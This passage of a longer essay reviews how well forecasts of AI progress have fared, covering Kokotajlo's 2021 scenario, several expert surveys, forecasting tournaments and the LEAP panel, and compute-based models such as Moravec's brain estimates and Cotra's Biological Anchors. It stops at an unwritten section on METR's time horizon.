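Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the route. He foresaw that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, let them write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then combine them into agents. He expected companies to train the agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He told Collier that each stage had seemed the obvious next step, but that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

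Kokotajlo wrote the steps down beforehand, which makes it less suspicious to call them "obvious" after the event. They were also easier to see in 2021 than they would have been in 2014. GPT-3 already existed, so Kokotajlo, like Wilbur Wright in 1902, was extending something that partly worked, and he could borrow Cotra's estimates of how fast computing would grow.

His record doesn't show how well detailed forecasts do in general. He wrote the story for a workshop on imagined futures, and people still discuss it largely because its predictions turned out well. Praise for it can also be exaggerated. *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement of his next forecast, said that he "got it all right", but then listed exceptions such as his predictions about propaganda and the date of American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022.

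### Writing and mathematics before housework

Machines learned to write essays, program and prove theorems before they could clean a kitchen. Many people had expected a different order. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant could within about six years, and to write a good high-school essay within about ten. ChatGPT could write such an essay in 2022, six years after the survey. That year, one of the fastest laboratory robots for folding laundry took about two minutes per garment.

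In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne named three kinds of work that would be hard to automate: work that needs perception and skilled handling of objects, work that needs creativity, and work that needs social intelligence. The first kind has resisted automation, but language models have made a good deal of progress on the other two.

The roboticist Hans Moravec is often credited with foreseeing the order in which AI abilities actually arrived. In 1988 he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People find seeing and moving easy only because their brains became so good at them over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve.

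Moravec was right about movement, but only partly right about perception. By 2015 neural networks could name the objects in a standard set of photographs about as accurately as a trained person, years before they could write a decent essay. In a 1998 essay, he compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. But language models could hold a convincing conversation before they could prove anything a mathematician would want to publish.

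The supply of training material explains the actual order better than evolution does. The internet contains trillions of words and a vast amount of working code, but no comparable record of what hands feel and do while washing dishes. A computer can also quickly check millions of attempts at a program or a numerical answer, whereas a robot has to practice in real time or in an imperfect simulation. Moravec could hardly have used this explanation in 1988, before the World Wide Web existed.

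Some abilities that need no body also came late. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models finished the children's game *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. Ten months earlier, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who had watched DeepMind's agents in 2015 would probably have expected AI to finish the video game before doing that well at the Olympiad.

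### What 475 researchers said about scaling in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. About 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a judgment about large language models, although the question was about all current approaches.

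According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer. About 55% (roughly 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (roughly 150) answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the questions on AGI drew a similar response, the 76% is a share of far fewer than 475 people.

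Stuart Russell, who helped organize the report, gave Live Science two reasons for the doubt. He said the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive, and he argued that current networks are circuits that can represent many concepts only by becoming enormous, like a lookup table with gaps. As evidence, he pointed out that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other weaknesses named in the report, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events.

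Progress since then has weakened some of these arguments more than others. METR's estimate of the length of task the best models can handle rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, so planning has improved a great deal. Some respondents had mentioned that OpenAI's rumored GPT-5 had not appeared, but it came out in August 2025. Continual learning has proved harder, and Kokotajlo still counted it among the changes to come when he spoke to Collier in 2026.

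The survey also asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning built on the explicit logic of older AI. Of those who answered, 62% said at least half. Language models now do research-level mathematics with neural networks at their core, though they often use symbolic proof checkers as tools. Most respondents therefore seem to have been wrong about the route, unless the proof checkers account for much of this ability.

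Defenders of the 76% can reply that the systems of 2026 also rely on training on checkable problems, long reasoning, tools and teams of agents, so the respondents may have been right that size alone would not be enough. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes LeCun's version of the claim, that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Nobody has tested that, because companies did not stop at scaling.

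But the reply works less well for the question the survey asked. The survey did not define what counted as a current approach, and training on checkable problems arguably already was one, since OpenAI had released o1 six months before the report appeared and the report discussed reasoning models. If AGI arrives through a descendant of today's models, optimists and skeptics will disagree about whether to credit scaling or whatever engineers added along the way.

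Self-selection may explain AGI researchers' early dates, and it could also have affected this survey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them, so a survey of mostly academics would lean toward doubting those techniques.

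## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI progress

The AAAI survey of 2025 asked researchers which methods would lead to AGI, whereas most surveys of AI experts ask for dates. Some forecasting panels also ask questions whose answers will be known within a year or two. Enough of these questions now have answers to show how well people predicted AI progress between 2022 and 2026, although none of the answers concerns AGI itself.

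### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. In 2016 and 2022, her team wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has covered six conferences and journals. The team keeps its invitations vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. The team also pays respondents about $50 each so that people with no strong views reply too.

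| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the numbers of respondents. The team published its latest survey only in September 2026, and the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the dates. The gap between the forecast dates for automating tasks and for automating occupations has shrunk from 104 years to 56.

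About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. For the latest survey, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Two known gaps in the sample both make the forecast dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The leading AI companies also now publish less at these conferences, so their staff, who tend to expect faster progress, are probably underrepresented.

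The survey's forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that time. It moved by thirteen years over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The survey also recruited from four more venues that year, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to respondents' opinions.

The dates for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for change. Still, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and a similar cut would have brought a task that was eight years away forward by almost three years. Researchers evidently did not base the HLMI date on their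 forecasts for individual tasks. They may have been reporting a general impression of the field, which ChatGPT changed more than it changed their view of any one task.

### How three answers become one date

Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years within which a milestone has each chance of arriving. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the milestone arrives within each.

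In 2023, forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. People asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability put an even chance at 17 years, while people asked how probable HLMI was within a given number of years put it at 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between the two groups' answers.

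The headline date is the year when the mean of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, and other averages give different dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI arriving by 2048 at 0%, 1%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. The mean tends to be higher than the median for early years, because a few people who are nearly sure AGI will have arrived pull it up, and lower for late years, because a few people who think AGI is remote pull it down. The median forecast therefore starts rising later, approaches 100% sooner and looks more certain.

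The mean cannot usefully summarize the years respondents gave, because one extreme answer can distort it. Among respondents who named a year for an even chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away and the median was 70 years. A single answer of 300 million years could have produced that mean.

Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, since they arguably describe the same event and newspapers mostly report the earlier date. With both changes, the estimated chance of full automation is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean.

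The dates 2047, 2073 and 2116 all come from one survey, and a reader who wants the experts' date has to choose among them for reasons unrelated to AI. The experts disagree with each other even more. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting a range of years rather than a single year.

### The tournament of 2022

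In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks (see table).

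| AI result by 2025 | Chance from superforecasters | Chance from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than four. If they had been independent, the experts would have given the full set about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

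The experts' advantage looks weaker when their forecasts on climate technology are considered. Companies that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge.

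Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

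Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions of a different kind from the olympiad question. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The olympiad question concerned an event three years away, in a field where the rate of progress was changing.

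### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

The website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 people who replied came mostly through X and a newsletter, and most were fairly new to the field. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, about seventeen years earlier than the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

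| Question | Known when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
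| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, to 24% in the case of FrontierMath, so some people forecast with better information than others.)

The benchmark forecasts were good and clearly missed only on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid unwelcome attention. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk from medium to high, which it did. Several had argued that a model could hardly devise a new threat, but overlooked how much it might help a beginner with a known one.

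Revenue was the biggest surprise, growing almost fivefold from a rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earliest predicted higher scores for 2025 than those who expected it after 2030, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey offers no comparison with people who think it is a century away.

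### The LEAP panel in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people every month since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In the April and May 2026 wave, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Earlier waves covered topics such as robotics, security and the automation of AI research.

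Some LEAP questions ask people to predict what the panel itself will say, because nobody else can be relied on to judge a vague outcome. The institute initially misreported one such forecast, saying that experts gave a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance. They had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say this scenario best matched the state of AI. If every expert were certain of that share, none would expect the panel to choose the scenario, yet the original wording would suggest that they all gave it a 23% chance. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its wording after a reader criticized it.

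Panelists disagree widely, but most expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. In a blog summary of the panel's early results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's longer timelines with those of company leaders who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

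The experts' other answer about the same benchmark, that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, is harder to understand. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert either expected progress to slow sharply or, perhaps more likely, did not check one answer against the other. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

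In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than experts on both this benchmark and AGI, and their median date for AGI was 2047. They also changed their views on AI's importance more than experts did. LEAP uses a scale of technological impact on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters who answered both times raised their expected level for 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

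Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with the situation in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
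| METR horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in the spring |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July |

Todd graded his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss, but he does not flatter himself. In his most revealing forecast, made in August 2025, he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Months earlier, AI Digest readers had expected 40% by the end of 2025. The two surveys may have counted different test runs, but the readers' forecast was still much better, despite their having less information.

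### What went wrong with mathematics

In Grace's survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, slightly later than the answer from 2023. In the first wave of LEAP, experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, while the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

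AI solved its first Millennium problem, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the researchers' forecast, which gave an even chance by 2054, and the proof in September 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would have implied about a 4% chance for the 21 months between the survey and the proof, and events that unlikely do happen. (The milestone may also have come somewhat before the proof, because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.) But the same researchers had also expected slow progress on easier mathematics. In 2023 they thought it would take 22 years before AI could prove theorems good enough for the top journals. The olympiad and FrontierMath cases are further evidence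 against bad luck.

The survey's dates are also hard to reconcile. In December 2024 researchers expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2042, but not to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until twelve years later. The two dates do not strictly contradict each other, because no human worker can solve such problems on demand, and different people answered the two questions. But together they would mean that machines better than every living mathematician worked for twelve years without solving one such problem.

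Todd names three errors in his own reasoning. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. This was reasonable, since many people who excel in exams never discover anything. Benchmark scores could not test the idea, because the answers to benchmark questions are already known. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes a similar mistake about forecasting. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models suited the work, because they seemed to have few original insights near the limits of human knowledge. He gave up this view after models solved important open problems, and by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could find no significant difference between AI forecasters and skilled human ones.

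Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. In early 2025 he had only about a year of faster progress to go on, and a forecaster who always assumes that the latest acceleration will last will often be wrong. The new rate did continue, which makes his forecasts look timid in hindsight.

His remaining error was in arithmetic. He had not realized that, when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because the odds of solving a problem roughly double in both cases.

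FrontierMath shows how much the method of extrapolation matters. The record score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later. A straight-line extrapolation gives just under 70% by September 2026. The odds of solving a problem rose from 0.02 to 0.67 over the same year, a factor of about 33. At that rate, they would reach 9.1 after nine more months, which is a score of 90%. The actual score was 94%.

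The second method's apparent success depends on where the trend begins. Someone who started from the 24% that o3 reached in the last weeks of 2024 would have found that the odds only doubled during 2025, and would have predicted 54%. The data did not show which starting point was right. Extrapolating the trend is good advice, and the tournament supports it, but two careful people who follow it can get very different answers.

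Even if forecasters had predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly, they could not have used those scores to date the proofs, because nobody knew what score on solved problems indicated the ability to solve unsolved ones.

A few people expected the breakthrough. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting it in July 2025, and notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Todd looked for correct predictions after the event, so we can infer little from this one success about how Schmidt reached his forecast or how often he is right.

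### Whether everyone underestimates AI

Todd thinks almost everyone expected too little of AI. The main exception he makes is for the leaders of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

The unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks high-profile public predictions about AI, gives a very different impression. Its page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven predictions in September 2026. Five had been settled, and four of those had failed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The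 only successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Both records can be accurate. A prediction usually has to be bold to become famous, so a list of famous predictions will contain many whose dates were too early. Researchers who fill in a questionnaire have no audience to impress and can be more cautious, which will lead a panel of them to give many dates that are too late.

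Forecasts also vary widely with where people work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, where the survey was done, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect this of their own jobs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, reports that academics were more doubtful than company researchers that AI progress could become explosive. Company staff see unreleased models and use AI more, which should help them forecast, but their forecasts could be biased because they chose to work there and many will become rich if they are right.

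The definition of AGI matters at least as much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. The median respondent therefore expected AGI within about five years, whereas the median LEAP expert had said 2050 six months earlier. Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while LEAP requires one that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but sampling can't explain a gap of two decades.

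Forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI. The AI Digest readers overestimated progress on one software repair benchmark and expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

This success deserves only limited credit. National output and employment rarely change much in eighteen months, so anyone who predicted no change would have done well, as a no-change rule did in the 2022 tournament. The small changes in output and employment are also consistent with the surprising revenue. Revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year is enormous for two young companies, but it equals only about 0.3% of annual US output. AI companies can beat every revenue forecast for several years before economists notice much in the national accounts.

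Harder forecasts about the economy can't be checked yet. In a study published in 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for forecasts up to 2030. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI could do years of research in days. In that case, they expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 59.3%. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that all the groups expected moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly economic growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

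These answers combine a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about how capable AI would affect an economy. The record so far shows that many people expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. It provides almost no evidence about the economic effects, because no economy has yet had AI of the kind that the rapid scenario describes. An economist could greatly underestimate the chance of rapid progress and still be right that growth would stay below 4%.

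In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose long-range views to trust. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100 was close to zero. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

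## Models that calculate an arrival date

Some forecasters calculate an arrival date for AGI. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, such as computing power, estimate how much of it AGI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that amount. Critics can then check each number separately, whereas people who answer a survey don't have to explain how they arrived at a date. If the calculated date turns out wrong, critics may be able to identify which number was wrong.

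### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec made calculations of this kind from the 1970s on. The best-known version, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did similar work. A retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec projected the fall in computing costs forward and expected $1,000 machines with that much power in the 2020s.

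Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The chess computer's specialized chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

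The hardware arrived roughly on time, but the humanlike robots did not arrive with it. In 2025, a graphics card that cost about $1,000 could do more than 50 trillion higher-precision operations a second, or several hundred trillion of the lower-precision operations that neural networks use.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. In 1998 the best supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought AI would have to wait for cheap computers because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson challenged this assumption by asking why, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Companies later did something like this, and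 by 2023 a single training run could cost more than $100 million.

Yet Moravec foresaw why such spending could make sense. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning once, so that the maker could then copy the results into every robot. A computer that powerful, performing 10¹⁷ operations a second, could have done the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations of GPT-3's training in about five weeks, but would have needed about 16 years for the largest training run of 2024.

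Moravec's earlier dates show how much his forecasts depend on the assumed budget. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought engineers could close the gap between computers and brains in ten years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that his first date, worked out in 1974, assumed an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2030. His estimate of how much computation the brain does had also risen a hundredfold. By his figures, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every ten years, so the higher estimate added only about ten years to the forecast, while lowering the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 added more than thirty.

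Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 1999 he expected a $4,000 computer to reach it by 2019 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. Even on a generous count, the hardware of 2019 fell short by a factor of about a hundred. His date for the Turing test looks much better, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, although Kurzweil had a harder test in mind. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared several estimates of the brain's power and argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, a forecast that is also still open. The brain estimates evidently did not decide the outcome, since Kurzweil may yet be right about the date despite his wrong hardware forecast, while Moravec was right about the hardware but the robots he predicted did not arrive.

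### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, estimated the computation needed to train an AI system, whereas Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run one. It also included the growth of spending, which Moravec had left out. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train AGI with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast companies will increase their spending on training.
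3. Estimate how fast the price of an operation will fall.
4. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce the number of operations needed.

Multiplying the results of steps 2 to 4 gives the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available, adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it. The calculated arrival date is when effective compute reaches the amount from step 1.

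Cotra estimated the computation needed to train AGI from several biological comparisons and gave each a weight. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as much. The resulting forecast was a wide probability distribution with a median of about 2053. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 without producing AGI, so the lowest estimate has already proved insufficient.

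In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research before they reach AGI. This moved the median arrival date to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review explained that this speedup can't account for how early the dates now look, because it had barely begun to have an effect.

The review used a report card by John Crox, who compared both models with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centers. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their large mistake was on algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the measured gain was about 200% a year, a tripling.

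A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI requires 10¹⁰ times the effective compute now available. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the wait in years is

10 / log₁₀ g

Epoch measured 3.6-fold yearly growth in computation. The table combines this with different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Wait |
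|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7-fold | 14.9 years |
| 1.7-fold (the study she relied on) | 6.1-fold | 12.8 years |
| 3-fold (measured) | 10.7-fold | 9.7 years |

The middle row comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match the winning image-recognition network of 2012 had halved every 16 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a machine nobody had built, which might also require progress on several separate problems. In the example, her caution accounts for about two of the five extra years. The other three come from the study's 16-month figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching a 2012 network, where researchers have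 already made the obvious improvements.

Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment. People still quoted the 2050s, and few of them would have known how heavily that date depended on her estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Whether anyone knows the required amount

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021 in an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He divided the timing of AGI into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Available computing power follows a smooth curve. Researchers' knowledge is much harder to measure, and people know almost nothing about the third unknown, so in his view nobody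 can calculate a date from the curve.

He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky was also confident that a skilled enough designer could build a general intelligence with less computation than a brain uses, though he did not say how much less. He reasoned that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so brains have to do many things at once. A fast computer can imitate a thousand slow processors working in parallel by doing their steps one after another, but the reverse is not always possible.

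Holden Karnofsky, whose organization had published Cotra's work, replied that he used the model to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. He argued that if the methods of 2020 would work with some enormous amount of computation, a better method could only make AGI arrive earlier. This supports using the model to estimate the latest plausible date, provided that existing methods would work at some scale, but it doesn't support a median in the 2050s.

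Another reply is that an error in the threshold shifts the date less when compute grows quickly. Under Moore's law, an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the date by 20 years, but with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, it shifts the date by about three. Growth that fast can't last for decades, because spending would outgrow the economy, and once growth slows, the threshold matters a great deal again. Cotra expected spending to slow.

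Events have favored Cotra over Yudkowsky on how AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky correctly identified knowledge of algorithms as a weak point in her forecast of the date, and her estimate for it turned out to be the least accurate number in the calculation. But he gave no better way to choose between 2035 and 2060. Two years later, a survey of AI researchers gave 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cotra's median was earlier, so if AGI arrives in the 2030s, her much-criticized calculation will have been closer than the survey.

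### METR's time horizon

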